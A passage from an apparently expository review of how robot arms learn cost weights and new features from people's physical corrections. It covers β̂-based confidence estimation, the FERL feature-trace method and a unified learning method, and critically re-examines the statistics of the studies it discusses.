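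Like that rule, the separate estimates do not account for a push meant to correct two features at once. A person who wants the cup both lower and further from the laptop might push diagonally, with (2, −2). Each half of the push then counts as wasted effort in the estimate for the other feature, and β̂ is 0.25 for both. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) explicitly assume in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a correction concerns one feature at a time.

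*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* tested the assumption that people trade precision against effort, using more than 1,950 corrections by 60 people. Precision meant how close the gripper was to the correct position and angle when the person let go, and effort was the torque they applied, added up over time. Precision rose with effort, but the correlation was weak in every condition. When the robot was often mistaken, the correlation was significantly weaker if it exaggerated its movements to reveal its goal than if it took short, efficient paths.

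This gives the estimator limited support. A person can work harder to be more precise and still push in an inefficient direction, perhaps because they are sitting down and can't reach over the arm. The estimator also measures effort as torque at the robot's joints, which may not match how hard the push feels to the person.

### Calibration with labelled pushes

A β̂ of 0.0625 looks low compared with 25, but the formula has no cutoff for what counts as low. Bobu and colleagues therefore introduced a hidden variable E (called relevance in the 2018 paper), which is 1 if some weighting of the known features explains the push and 0 if none does. They then measured which values of β̂ tend to occur with each value of E.

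This requires pushes for which the answer is already known. Researchers asked twelve people to each correct a JACO arm carrying a cup by changing a particular feature: the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. The arm followed a fixed path under impedance control and did not learn from the pushes. Participants intervened only once per run, so each recording contained a single correction.

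Afterwards, the researchers computed what β̂ would have been if the robot had only some of the features, so the same push could serve as an example of both an explained and an unexplained correction. A push to straighten the cup is explained if the robot has a feature for the cup's angle, but unexplained if its only features concern the table.

β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). For unexplained ones, it stayed close to 0. Explained pushes had a higher average but a wide spread, since some people corrected the arm much more efficiently than others. The unexplained pushes also changed the counts of the known features by amounts that were far from negligible, so a robot using the 2017 rule would have learned something wrong from them.

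The p-value treats hundreds of estimates from 12 people as nearly independent, so it probably overstates the evidence. A difference in averages also doesn't show how often a robot would misjudge an individual push. With such a wide spread, some clumsy corrections of a known feature must look much like corrections of a missing one.

For each feature, the researchers fitted two chi-squared distributions, which are skewed curves over positive numbers. One describes β̂ for explained pushes, and the other describes it for unexplained pushes. During a task, the robot applies Bayes' rule to the two curves:

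P(E = 1 | β̂) = P(β̂ | E = 1) / (P(β̂ | E = 1) + P(β̂ | E = 0))

This version assumes that, before the robot looks at the force, a push is equally likely to be explained or unexplained. If a β̂ of 25 is 19 times as likely for explained pushes as for unexplained ones, the probability that the push was explained is 19/20, or 0.95.

Calibration also keeps the choice of λ from affecting the probabilities, as long as the designer uses the same λ for the calibration data and for new pushes. Doubling λ, for example, halves β̂ for every push in both sets.

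### Scaling the update

The robot now has to turn this probability into a change in the weights. As before, ΔΦ is the change in the feature counts. If the push was explained, Bobu and colleagues use the 2017 approximation, in which ΔΦ has a likelihood of exp(−θ · ΔΦ). If it was not, they treat ΔΦ as random noise around zero that has nothing to do with θ:

P(ΔΦ | E = 0) = (ν/π)^(m/2) exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)

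where m is the number of features and ν sets how narrow the noise is. A larger ν means that accidental changes are usually small.

The robot adds the two possibilities together, each multiplied by its probability given β̂, and combines the sum with a Gaussian prior centred on its current weights. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

θ′ = θ − αw ΔΦ, with w = G₁ / (G₁ + G₀)

where

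- G₁ = P(E = 1 | β̂) exp(−θ′ · ΔΦ)
- G₀ = P(E = 0 | β̂) (ν/π)^(m/2) exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)

The number w is the probability that the push was explained, given β̂ and the feature change. The update is the same as the 2017 rule if w is 1, and the weights don't change if w is 0.

Suppose each of the two pushes lowers the height count by 0.2, α = 1, ν = π, and the height weight starts at 0. Suppose also calibration gives a probability of 0.95 for the straight push and 0.05 for the sideways one. With ν = π, the factor in front of the noise term is 1, and exp(−π × 0.04) is 0.88.

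For the straight push, G₁ is about 0.95 and G₀ is 0.05 × 0.88 = 0.044, so w is 0.96 and the height weight rises by 0.19. For the sideways push, G₁ is about 0.05 and G₀ is 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.84, so w is 0.056 and the height weight rises by 0.01.

| Push | β̂ | Assumed probability that it was explained | Weight change, 2017 rule | Weight change, scaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −2) | 25 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
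| (4, −2) | 0.0625 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

These figures use the old weight to compute G₁, whereas the exact equation uses the new one, θ′. Since θ′ then appears on both sides and cannot be isolated, the robot has to solve the equation numerically, for example with Newton's method. Here, putting 0.19 back into G₁ changes the result only in the fourth decimal place.

The scaled update slows unintended learning but does not stop it. In the algorithm as Bobu and colleagues write it, the robot judges each push separately, so low confidence about one push doesn't carry over to the next. If the person kept pushing sideways in the same direction and each update raised the weight by about 0.01, about 18 updates would raise it as much as a single update under the 2017 rule. With the joint belief, by contrast, repeated pushes lowered the robot's confidence.

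### How the noise setting can go wrong

ν must be chosen more carefully than λ. Bobu and colleagues show that if ν is very small or very large, G₀ shrinks towards zero and the robot goes back to learning from every correction. A very small ν spreads the noise so widely that any particular change is improbable, while a very large ν makes the noise too narrow to account for a change of 0.2. In the example, the sideways push would raise the height weight by 0.15 with ν = 0.001 and by 0.19 with ν = 200, instead of by 0.01.

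Even with ν = π, the robot can learn a lot from a push it rates as poorly explained. Suppose a push has the same probability of 0.05 but lowers the height count by 1 instead of 0.2. Accidental changes of that size are rare under the noise model, so w and the height weight both rise to 0.71. The robot is therefore least cautious about the pushes that change its features most, and these can also do the most harm.

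Bobu and colleagues recommend using the labelled pushes to set ν, by checking that the weights barely change when E is 0 and change by a suitable amount when E is 1. They have no automatic way to do this. A designer who adds a feature has to collect pushes for it, fit its two curves and check ν again. The designer also has to know what each person in the calibration data was trying to do, and in this study the researchers knew because they told participants what to do.

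### Twelve people, with and without the missing feature

The robot did not learn during the calibration study, so Bobu and colleagues ran a second study to see whether estimating β helped during a task. None of the 12 participants had used the robot before, and ten had technical backgrounds. Each person worked with two versions of the JACO arm. One always learned from pushes, using a fixed β, and the other estimated β for each push.

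The arm took a cup from the participant and put it on the table. In two of the four tasks, it carried the cup too high, and in the other two, it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. In the tasks where it lacked the feature, the researchers also told participants to correct any other unwanted changes they noticed.

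As in the 2017 study, the researchers chose the right answer and showed it to participants, who then practised once and completed two recorded rounds. The participants did not know how either version worked, and they used the versions in random order.

Bobu and colleagues measured regret as the difference in feature counts between the desired trajectory and the actual one. They also measured the length of the path the weights took during learning. If a robot raises a weight from 0 to 0.2 and then lowers it back to 0, the path length is 0.4. A long path is a sign that the robot repeatedly learned things it had to unlearn.

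| Estimated β compared with fixed β | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower (p = 0.001) |
| Path length of the weights | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter (p = 0.0025) |

The right-hand column shows the main result. When people corrected something the robot had no feature for, estimating β kept the robot from getting worse at parts of the task it had been doing properly. In an example from the same paper, a robot whose only feature is distance from the table carries a mug at the wrong angle, and a person keeps straightening it. With a fixed β, the robot interprets each twist as a correction to height, and its path swings up and down. With an estimated β, the path stays smooth.

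The other column is about whether caution slows a robot's learning when the robot does have the right feature. Bobu and colleagues conclude that their method was not inferior. With 12 people, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence for this conclusion, although a p-value of 0.9991 suggests that average regret was almost identical.

Participants also filled in a survey. They reported less unintended learning with the estimated β, including less need to undo their own corrections (p = 0.0046). They reported no significant difference in whether the robot did the task the way they wanted (p = 0.348) or understood how they wanted it done (p = 0.46).

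Bobu and colleagues predicted that people would feel a difference between the two methods only when the robot lacked the feature. The published tests compare the methods over all four tasks together, so the results fit this prediction but do not establish it. The degrees of freedom in the paper also don't match the p-values. An F value of 9.15 with 1 and 7 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is still below the usual 0.05 threshold.

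Planning took longer than the ideal 17 milliseconds. Once the robot registered a push, it ignored further force readings until it had finished the update and found a new path. Participants could feel the arm change course at that point and let go. The paper calls the method "close to real-time", which seems accurate.

### What the robot still cannot do

A robot that recognises that it cannot explain a push still carries the mug at the wrong angle. It avoids learning something false about the table, but the person who wanted the mug upright has to hold it there for the rest of the journey, as they would with plain impedance control. This may be why participants saw less unintended learning but did not feel that the robot did the task better.

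Caution can also stop the robot from learning about features it does have. Mehta and colleagues, who compared this method with StROL, point out that it learns only from pushes that are close to the best way of changing a known feature. If a person's pushes are very noisy, the robot may therefore learn nothing, and the arm would keep returning to its old path however often they correct it. Their comparison gave the robot every relevant feature, so any doubt about whether those features could explain a push was misplaced.

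A low β̂ also does not show what is wrong. Lourenço and colleagues describe a robot that learned to keep away from a laptop while the laptop stood in one place. When somebody moves the laptop, the robot still has the feature, but the feature is tied to the old position, so a push away from the laptop looks unexplained. If the robot learned a new feature each time this happened, its list of features would keep growing, and so would the risk of explaining pushes by coincidence.

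As a remedy, when β̂ is low for every feature, the robot shifts both the planned and the bent trajectory back to where the object used to be and computes β̂ again. In a simulated example, the laptop feature was zero along both trajectories near the laptop's new position. After the shift, its count fell from 20.13 on the planned trajectory to 18.6 on the bent one, and the smallest push with that effect was the same as the person's actual push. The laptop feature therefore explained the correction, and the robot moved that feature to the laptop's new position. A second feature, distance from a vase, did not change. The smallest push that leaves a feature unchanged is no push, so all the person's effort counted as waste and β̂ for the vase was low.

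If β̂ stays low for every feature even after the shift, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks for help. Lourenço and colleagues tested this only in a simulation with two objects, using a cursor to push the arm. They acknowledge that someone still has to tune the threshold between a small and a large β̂ beforehand. Like Bobu and colleagues, they cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people push.

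The evidence for the estimator comes from a narrow setting. In both studies of pushes, the same kind of arm carried a cup past objects that stayed in known positions, and the cost function used only a few features. *beta adaptive pHRI*, the code for the papers, lets a user switch between the 2017 rule, the one-feature-at-a-time rule and the estimated β. It lists four features for the arm: distance from the table, from a person and from a laptop, and the angle of the cup. All of these are easy to see and to correct by hand. The computation grows in proportion to the number of features, so a longer list would not make it impossibly slow, but neither study tested whether β̂ still separates the two kinds of push with dozens of features.

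The 2018 paper already described the next step, identifying the missing feature and adding it to the robot's model. Bobu and colleagues saw no way to do this from the push alone, because a single correction shows one movement at one place in the room and too many possible features would fit it.

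## Teaching the robot the feature it lacks (2020 to 2022)

A single push fits too many possible features, so a robot that lacks a feature has to ask the person for more information. It could ask for demonstrations of the whole task and learn from them with deep inverse reinforcement learning. In this method, a neural network learns the reward directly from the raw state, here the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects, so nobody has to list features in advance. But a network this flexible can fit many different rewards to one demonstration. Someone who guides the cup around a laptop may want to protect the laptop, but the network could instead learn a reward for curved paths or for keeping the cup upright.

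*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) had the robot ask the person to teach it only the missing feature. The person moves the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is absent, and a small neural network learns the feature from these movements. The method, called FERL, first appeared as a preprint in June 2020. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended it to robots that start with no features.

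### From an unexplained push to a new weight

FERL adds a lesson to the usual cycle of pushing, updating and replanning:

1. Someone pushes the arm. The robot records how far the push moves it off its path, 100 times a second, and estimates β̂ from the first of these readings.
2. If β̂ is above a threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual.
3. If β̂ is below the threshold, the robot pauses the task and asks for feature traces.
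4. It trains a network on the traces and adds the network's output to its list of features, with a weight of 0.
5. It goes back to the recorded push, computes how the push changed the new feature, and updates the weights.
6. The arm returns to where it was before the lesson, and the robot plans a new path.

The new feature has a weight of 0 in the fourth step, so it has no effect at first. The robot learns from the traces what closeness to a person is, for example, but not how much it matters compared with height or efficiency. The original push provides evidence about that.

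In the earlier example, a robot that updated one weight at a time set the laptop weight to −0.08 after a push away from the person's chest. Suppose the robot has now learned a feature for closeness to the person, and the same push lowers that feature's count from 0.50 to 0.30. With α = 1, the new feature's weight becomes 0 − 1 × (0.30 − 0.50) = 0.20. Bobu and colleagues also update only the weight of the feature that changed most, which is now the new one, so the laptop weight stays at 0.

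The researchers used a threshold of 0.1, without extensive tuning. It falls between the β̂ values of the two invented pushes in the previous section (25 and 0.0625), but another robot might need a different threshold.

A false alarm is now more disruptive. A robot that only held back its update would ignore one clumsy push, but this one stops work and asks for a lesson, possibly about a feature it already has. The algorithm also doesn't recompute β̂ after the lesson, so it never checks whether the new feature explains the push. Bobu and colleagues suggest such a check as future work. They also suggest showing the person a picture of the learned feature, or some behaviour it would produce, and letting them accept or reject it.

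### A trace for distance from the laptop

To teach the robot to keep the cup away from a laptop, the person takes hold of the arm and places its hand directly above the middle of the laptop. They then move it outwards until they are comfortable with the distance. The robot records the states along the way as a trace, s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. It assumes that the feature never increases from one state to the next, and that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest.

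One trace covers only one direction, so the person gives several, moving outwards on different sides and starting at different heights. The heights vary because the robot should avoid passing over the laptop at any height. If every trace stayed 10 centimetres above the keyboard, the robot would have no evidence about a cup at 40 centimetres.

To give a trace, the person only has to know which way is better, and never has to put a number on a state. Bobu and colleagues considered asking for numerical labels, but the robot would need a great many of them, and people are unreliable at giving precise numbers for their preferences.

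Traces also cover states that good demonstrations leave out. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee would never hold it over the keyboard, but a laptop trace begins there. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) collects traces in extended reality, partly because a virtual robot can't damage anything when someone puts it in a bad position.

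Some features need more than traces that run from the highest value to the lowest. Suppose the robot should avoid the space above two objects and, to a lesser extent, the gap between them. A trace that starts in the gap doesn't begin at the highest value. The person can therefore tell the robot roughly where a trace starts or ends within the feature's range. If a trace starts at 80%, the robot adds the missing 20% of the range to the starting point's value before comparing it with other starting points.

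### Learning from ordered pairs

The network takes a state s and outputs a number φ(s), the value of the new feature there. To train it, Bobu and colleagues split the traces into pairs of states. They model the probability that s has more of the feature than s′ as

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the Boltzmann model with two options. It gives both orders a nonzero probability, so training is still possible when a trace wobbles a little.

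Within a trace, every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. The monotonicity loss penalises the network when it considers the recorded order unlikely:

L_order = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′)

where the sum runs over all pairs in which s came before s′ in the same trace. Suppose a trace has three states, 0, 15 and 30 centimetres from the laptop, and the untrained network gives them values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The first two are in the wrong order, and the loss is 0.74 + 0.51 + 0.47 = 1.73, after rounding. If training changes the values to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss falls to 1.40.

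This loss never compares states from different traces. One trace could fall from 0.9 to 0.6 and another from 0.4 to 0.1, and both would be in perfect order, even though both began above the laptop. The robot would then treat one side of the laptop as worse than the other. The second loss therefore ties the traces together at their ends:

L_tie = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

The sum runs over every pair of starting states and every pair of final states. Each term is smallest when the two states have the same value, because the model then gives each order a probability of 50%. Bobu and colleagues also tried penalising the squared difference between the two values, but the results were worse.

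Even a few traces provide many pairs. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the 2021 paper, contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs, so ten traces of that length contain 7,410. Ten starting states form 45 pairs and ten final states form another 45, which makes 90 ties. (The journal version gives the average as 31 states, which would make 4,650 ordered pairs.)

The 7,410 pairs contain much less information than 7,410 separate judgements would. In a trace of 39 states, the 38 comparisons between neighbours imply all the others. The traces also give only an order, so they cannot show how quickly the feature should fall. Someone who thinks 5 centimetres from the laptop is terrible and 10 is nearly fine may give the same trace as someone who thinks the risk falls steadily with distance.

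The ordered pairs easily outweigh the ties. A tie between two traces contributes 1.43 to the loss if they start at 0.9 and 0.5, and 1.39 if they start at the same value. That difference gives little incentive to match the starting values, and there are about 80 ordered pairs for every tie. In their experiments, Bobu and colleagues included each tie five times and multiplied the tie loss by 10, so each tie counted 50 times and the 90 ties had the weight of 4,500 pairs.

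The network is small, with two layers of 64 units. The method rescales the network's output using the lowest and highest values in the training data, so that the weight on a learned feature can be compared with the weights on the other features.

### Six features taught by experts

The researchers first taught the features themselves on a real JACO arm. They gave 20 traces for each of four features and 40 for each of two harder ones.

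| Feature | Where it is highest | How the traces ran |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the table | High above the table | From a height down to the table |
| Cup angle | Cup upside down | Turning the cup upright |
| Laptop | Directly above the laptop | Outwards to 30 centimetres |
| Laptop in a new place | Directly above the laptop | The same, with the laptop in several places |
| Closeness to a person | Right in front of the person | Away from the person, further in front than to the sides |
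| Two objects | Above either object | Outwards from an object, along the line between them, or sideways from that line |

For each feature, they compared the network's output with the correct value at 10,000 random positions within the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. They repeated this with ten different selections of traces and scaled the errors so that an untrained network had an error of 1.

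The learned features were much closer to the correct ones than the untrained networks were (p < 0.0001). With more traces, errors generally fell and the choice of traces mattered less. Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features well. With ten, most features closely resembled the correct ones, but the network learned only the general shape of the feature involving two objects.

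An untrained network is a weak baseline, so the maps of the learned features and the tests far from the traces are better evidence than the p-value. The fourth feature is also encouraging because, given traces with several laptop positions, the network could learn to follow the laptop instead of memorising one spot on the table, although this took more data.

### Correlations in the raw state

The raw state consisted of 27 coordinates for the robot's joints and the objects, plus nine numbers for the orientation of the robot's hand. In the main tests, the network received only the coordinates or only the orientation, whichever was relevant to the feature. This gave the teachers an advantage that a person at home would not have.

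The researchers did this because parts of the raw state are correlated. When a person moves the robot's hand away from a laptop, the elbow and wrist move too, and the hand may turn. All of these change steadily along the trace, so any of them could explain the order of the states. The network may learn a feature of the elbow that fits the traces but is wrong when the arm reaches the same place in a different posture.

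When the network received all 36 numbers, its errors rose for every feature, most of all for closeness to a person and for the laptop in a new place. Bobu and colleagues then tried having the robot choose the input automatically. Using half the traces, it briefly trained one network on the coordinates and another on the orientation, then kept whichever better predicted the order of states in the other half. This picked the right kind of input about 85% of the time, but a wrong choice made the feature worse. The robot could also ask the person whether the feature concerns position or orientation.

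The same problem appeared within the coordinates when the network learned the feature for two objects. Given all 27 coordinates, it missed the finer structure, but given only the nine for the hand and the two objects, it learned that structure too. More sensors can therefore make a feature harder to teach unless the person also gives more varied traces. Bobu and colleagues say this is why extending the method to images would require further work.

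Careful movement of the arm can't remove every correlation. In October 2026, Ngui and colleagues tested FERL again, using traces they had generated themselves. It learned to avoid a laptop that stood alone. But when a harmless cup stood beside the laptop, neither FERL nor any of their own models could identify from arm movements which object mattered, because moving away from one also meant moving away from the other. Ngui and colleagues therefore propose that people also give traces by moving the objects. FERL also had no input for an object's attributes, so it learned the same feature whether the cup in the robot's hand was open or closed.

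### A comparison with learning from demonstrations

To test whether the robot would have done better by asking for complete demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a deep reward network in three tasks. In each, the robot had a feature for the cup's angle, which did not matter, and one feature that did, but it lacked a second, equally important feature. In the first task, it had a feature for the table but not the laptop. In the second, it had one for the laptop but not the table, and in the third, one for the table but not closeness to a person.

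The deep network was trained with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In each round, the planner took the start and goal of a demonstration and found a path between them that was good under the current reward. Training then raised the reward of the demonstrated path and lowered that of the planned path. The network had two layers of 128 units and took the 27 raw coordinates as input. Its last layer combined what it had learned with the known features, so it did not have to relearn them.

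To give this method good data, the researchers recorded demonstrations from varied starting points, some about the missing feature, some about the known one and some about both. Ten demonstrations provided 610 states on average, compared with 390 for ten traces. FERL also received pushes, which it used to set the weights.

To measure reward error, the researchers rescaled each learned reward to run from 0 to 1 and compared it with the correct reward at the 10,000 test positions. FERL had the lower error in all three tasks, whatever the amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001), and its error fell steadily with more traces. The deep network's error did not fall steadily with more data. It depended heavily on which demonstrations the network had received, which suggests that the network was fitting the details of those demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that many more demonstrations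 might solve this, but providing them would take the person more work.

To test whether more accurate rewards led to better movements, the researchers planned paths between 100 random start-goal pairs under each reward learned after ten traces or ten demonstrations. They scored each path with the correct reward and divided by the score of the path planned under the correct reward. FERL's paths were again better (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001).

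The methods differed much less clearly in behaviour than in reward error. The published F values imply that the choice of method accounts for about 36% of the variation in reward error, after controlling for task and amount of data, but only about 2.5% of the variation in path quality. One likely reason is that many random paths don't go near the laptop or the person, so a mistake in the reward there doesn't make those paths worse. The 600 paths also seem to come from only six learned rewards, one for each method and task, in which case the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

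The journal version adds a third measure, the probability that each learned reward assigns to the paths the correct reward would produce. This probability was higher for FERL's rewards.

The correct reward in every task was a weighted sum of a few features, which favored FERL because it assumes this form, while the deep network had to find it among many others. FERL's advantage might be smaller if a person's preferences interact, for instance if height matters only above the laptop. FERL could in principle combine its features with a more flexible function, but Bobu and colleagues kept the sum so that a few pushes or demonstrations would be enough to learn the weights.

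### Twelve people and a simulated arm

The expert tests show what is possible when the teacher knows how the algorithm works. The researchers planned to have other people teach the real arm, but because of the COVID-19 pandemic they used a simulator in which participants dragged the arm with a mouse. They recruited 12 people aged 18 to 30, 11 of them men and all with technical backgrounds.

Participants watched a video and read a manual with examples of good and bad traces. They then spent about ten minutes teaching a practice feature, distance from a person, and the researchers showed them the result and explained what they could have done better. After that, participants gave ten traces, without feedback, for each of three features: distance from the table, distance from the laptop, and a measure of closeness to a person that calls for more space in front of the person than at the sides.

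The researchers compared these features with 12 expert versions and 12 untrained networks for each task. The untrained networks had significantly larger errors than both the participants' features and the experts' (p < 0.0001 for each). The difference between participants and experts was not significant (p = 0.0964).

This result is compatible with the participants teaching as well as the experts, since a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur about one time in ten if there were no real difference. But it is also compatible with the participants being noticeably worse, which a larger study might have detected, so it does not show that the two groups taught about equally well. To show that, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how large a gap was acceptable, then show that the data ruled out a larger one. Bobu and colleagues make the weaker claim that the participants'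 features were much closer to the experts' than to the untrained ones, and say they expect novices to do somewhat worse.

The researchers made each feature's 12 expert versions from sets of ten traces drawn from the same 20, so these versions probably varied less than features from 12 different experts would.

In the survey, participants clearly agreed that it was easy to think of traces and that they understood how the traces influenced the feature. Their answers about whether teaching was quick or mentally demanding did not differ significantly from neutral. Several blamed the simulator, and one wrote, "I know what it wants, but the interface makes it difficult". Distance in three dimensions is hard to judge on a flat screen, so a real arm might be easier to use, but this study could not test that.

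People also seemed to have some sense of how well they had taught. Those who did better than average on all three features were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results (p = 0.001). A robot might therefore get useful information by asking people how well they think they taught it.

Next, the researchers used the participants' features to learn rewards in the three tasks from the earlier comparison. Each time, the robot had one feature taught by a participant and two correct features from the designer, and an expert's corrections set the weights. These rewards had lower errors than the deep network's (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001), even though the network had learned from experts' demonstrations on the real arm. So an imperfect feature can still be useful when the robot's other features are correct.

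However, the researchers told participants which feature to teach and showed them a three-dimensional picture of its correct values. No participant went through the whole loop, in which a person pushes the robot because something bothers them and the push triggers a request for traces. Bobu and colleagues think it fair to assume that someone who has just corrected a robot knows what they were correcting. That is plausible when the robot is holding a cup above a laptop, but a person may push the arm because its movement feels wrong, without being able to say why. The study therefore shows that people can turn a known feature into traces, but not that they can identify the feature themselves.

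### Teaching every feature before the task

FERL was designed for a robot with an incomplete list of features. In the journal version, Bobu and colleagues also start from an empty list, as might happen if a designer or a new owner wanted to define the robot's objective from scratch. The person teaches one feature after another with traces and then gives a few demonstrations of the whole task, from which the robot learns the weights. In cost form, the update is

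θ′ = θ − α(average Φ of the demonstrations − average Φ of the planned trajectories)

The planned trajectories are the best ones the robot can find under its current weights. The robot applies the same rule as for a push, but with a demonstration in place of the bent path. It repeats this for 50 rounds and plans new trajectories each time.

The researchers tested this in three tasks with one, two and three features, all equally important. This time, the deep network received only raw coordinates. The largest amounts of data, calculated from average lengths of 64 states for a demonstration and 31 for a trace, were as follows.

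| Features that mattered | Deep network | FERL |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 10 demonstrations (640 states) | 10 traces and 1 demonstration (374 states) |
| Table and laptop | 20 demonstrations (1,280 states) | 20 traces and 2 demonstrations (748 states) |
| Table, laptop and person | 30 demonstrations (1,920 states) | 30 traces and 3 demonstrations (1,122 states) |

When experts taught the features, FERL's rewards had lower errors overall than the deep network's (F(1,535) = 148.8, p < 0.0001). The deep network eventually learned a good reward when only the table mattered, but did worse when it had to balance several features. This fits the reason for teaching features separately, which is that a demonstration mixes evidence about what matters with evidence about how much each thing matters, and the two are harder to separate when there are more features.

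The evidence about behaviour is weaker. Across all three tasks, the quality of the planned paths did not differ significantly. Bobu and colleagues suspected that including the easy first task obscured a difference, so they repeated the analysis without that task and found an advantage for FERL. They report p = 0.0097, although the published F value of 5.75 corresponds to p ≈ 0.017. Because they chose the second analysis after seeing the result of the first, the advantage is best treated as tentative until a further study tests it.

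With the features from the 12 participants, FERL had no reliable advantage in reward error over the deep network. The network again had the benefit of experts' demonstrations on the real arm, but it had the same benefit when only one feature was missing, and FERL did better then. The difference is that the robot now had no correct features and had to build the whole reward from imperfect ones. Changing the weights can't correct errors within a feature, such as a laptop feature that peaks beside the laptop.

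This makes FERL more convincing as a way to fill a gap in a designer's list of features than as a way for novices to replace it. The designer still has to supply good features for most of what people care about.

### Wishes that are hard to trace

For all the features in these studies, it was clear where to start and which way to move. Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of a feature that may be too abstract to teach this way. Someone may know that a robot makes them uncomfortable but not where in the room comfort is lowest, or whether it depends on the arm's distance, speed or posture. They may first have to break comfort down into several simpler features, which designers used to do.

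Rules with a sharp boundary are also hard to teach with traces. If the cup must never cross the edge of the table, all positions inside the edge are equally acceptable and all positions outside it are equally bad. A trace across the edge therefore contains many pairs of states that should be tied, but the monotonicity loss treats them as ordered. Giving useful traces also takes more thought for slowing down near objects than for distance from them.

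The robot could help by choosing where each trace should start. Bobu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training several networks on the same traces and asking the person to start the next trace where the networks' outputs differ most. This might reduce the number of traces needed. It might also expose some false correlations, since a network that has learned about the elbow and one that has learned about the hand would give different outputs when the arm changes posture.

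The robot can use a learned feature in any method that takes a list of features. Merker and colleagues, for example, name learned features as one possible source for the list their robot asks people about. But someone still has to teach each feature. Bobu (2023), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, points out that a list of features helps only if it is complete, and calls for more ways to reduce the work of teaching them. At ten traces per feature, a person would have to guide the arm through fifty traces to teach five features that the designer did not foresee.

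## Learning without a feature list and from changes to the scene (2022 to 2026)

Instead of being taught features one after another, a robot can use a neural network to learn the whole cost from its raw state. Deep inverse reinforcement learning does this with demonstrations alone. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) trained the network on more kinds of input. People can guide the arm through the whole task, correct part of its motion, or say which of two trajectories they prefer. The robot converts all of this into comparisons.

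### Turning every input into a comparison

The network takes a state, such as the positions of the joints and nearby objects, and outputs a cost. A trajectory's total cost is the sum of the costs of its states. Training uses pairs of trajectories in which one should be better than the other. The loss pushes the better trajectory's total cost below the other's. FERL used the same loss to order the states within a trace.

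A demonstration comes without alternative trajectories, so the robot generates some. It adds random noise to the demonstrated trajectory and smooths it with the kind of matrix that the 2017 method used to spread a push along the path. Each result is a slightly different path that the person could have demonstrated but didn't.

| Input | Better trajectory | Worse trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The whole demonstration | Randomly bent copies of it |
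| Correction | The stretch the person changed | The robot's original version of that stretch, and randomly bent copies of the correction |
| Preference | The trajectory the person ranked higher | The trajectory the person ranked lower |

The robot adds the three losses together, and the number of comparisons it makes for each kind of input determines how much that kind counts.

The network learns from the bent copies that the person's path is better than anything close to it, which is risky if the path was clumsy. If someone drifts towards the laptop while lowering the cup, a copy that stays slightly further from the laptop counts as worse, although the person would probably have preferred it. Mehta and Losey assume that people's inputs are better than the alternatives on average, and acknowledge that this fails if someone makes the same mistake every time. For example, a person who can't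 reach across the table will always stop short, but could still compare two trajectories that go all the way across. Mehta and Losey therefore suggest that a robot might learn which kinds of feedback to trust, but they have not tested this.

The robot trains three networks on the same data and uses their average. It can also use their disagreements to choose which two trajectories to show the person. If two networks predict with certainty that the first trajectory is better and the third predicts the opposite with certainty, the person's answer provides 0.92 bits of information. If all three rate the trajectories as equally good, the answer provides no information, because neither choice would contradict any network's prediction.

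After each input, the robot retrains the networks, and a numerical optimiser finds a new trajectory for the next attempt. A correction therefore improves the robot's next attempt to carry the coffee but not the rest of the current one.

### With and without the right features

The main test compared the unified method with coactive learning and FERL, using simulated people and a real UR10 arm. The three tasks were to carry something close to the table, avoid passing over a laptop, and keep a cup upright. Each task had one feature for the distance to the goal and another for how the arm should get there. Depending on the condition, the robot knew both features, only the distance to the goal, or neither. Ten simulated people gave every method one demonstration and 19 corrections. The unified method received any known features as extra inputs to its network, so it had the same information as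 the others.

| Features the robot knew | Table | Laptop | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No significant difference from either method | Similar to coactive learning, worse than FERL | Worse than both |
| Only distance to the goal | Similar to coactive learning, better than FERL | Better than both | Better than both |
| Neither | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

The entries describe the unified method's regret after all 20 inputs. Coactive learning had little chance of doing well in the bottom row, because without features it has no weights to adjust. In the top row, the network's flexibility was a disadvantage. It had the cup's angle as an input but still did worse than the two methods that only had to find a weight for it.

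FERL's results are harder to explain, because it was designed for missing features and had learned about tables and laptops from only a few expert traces. In their procedure, Mehta and Losey give FERL ten traces for each missing feature in addition to the 20 inputs, but when discussing the results they describe it as learning the feature from the first four interactions. They don't report how accurate the learned features were, so it is unclear whether FERL learned poor features or used good ones badly.

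A second test shows more clearly what a missing feature does. Each of 500 simulated people gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions about which of two trajectories they preferred. The older method, DemPref, learned weights for a list of three features. With all three, it did better than the unified method. With only two, its trajectories got worse as people answered more questions, because it treated their answers as evidence about the two features it had. The unified method, which had no feature list, ended up with lower regret than DemPref with two features.

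### Fifteen people and four methods

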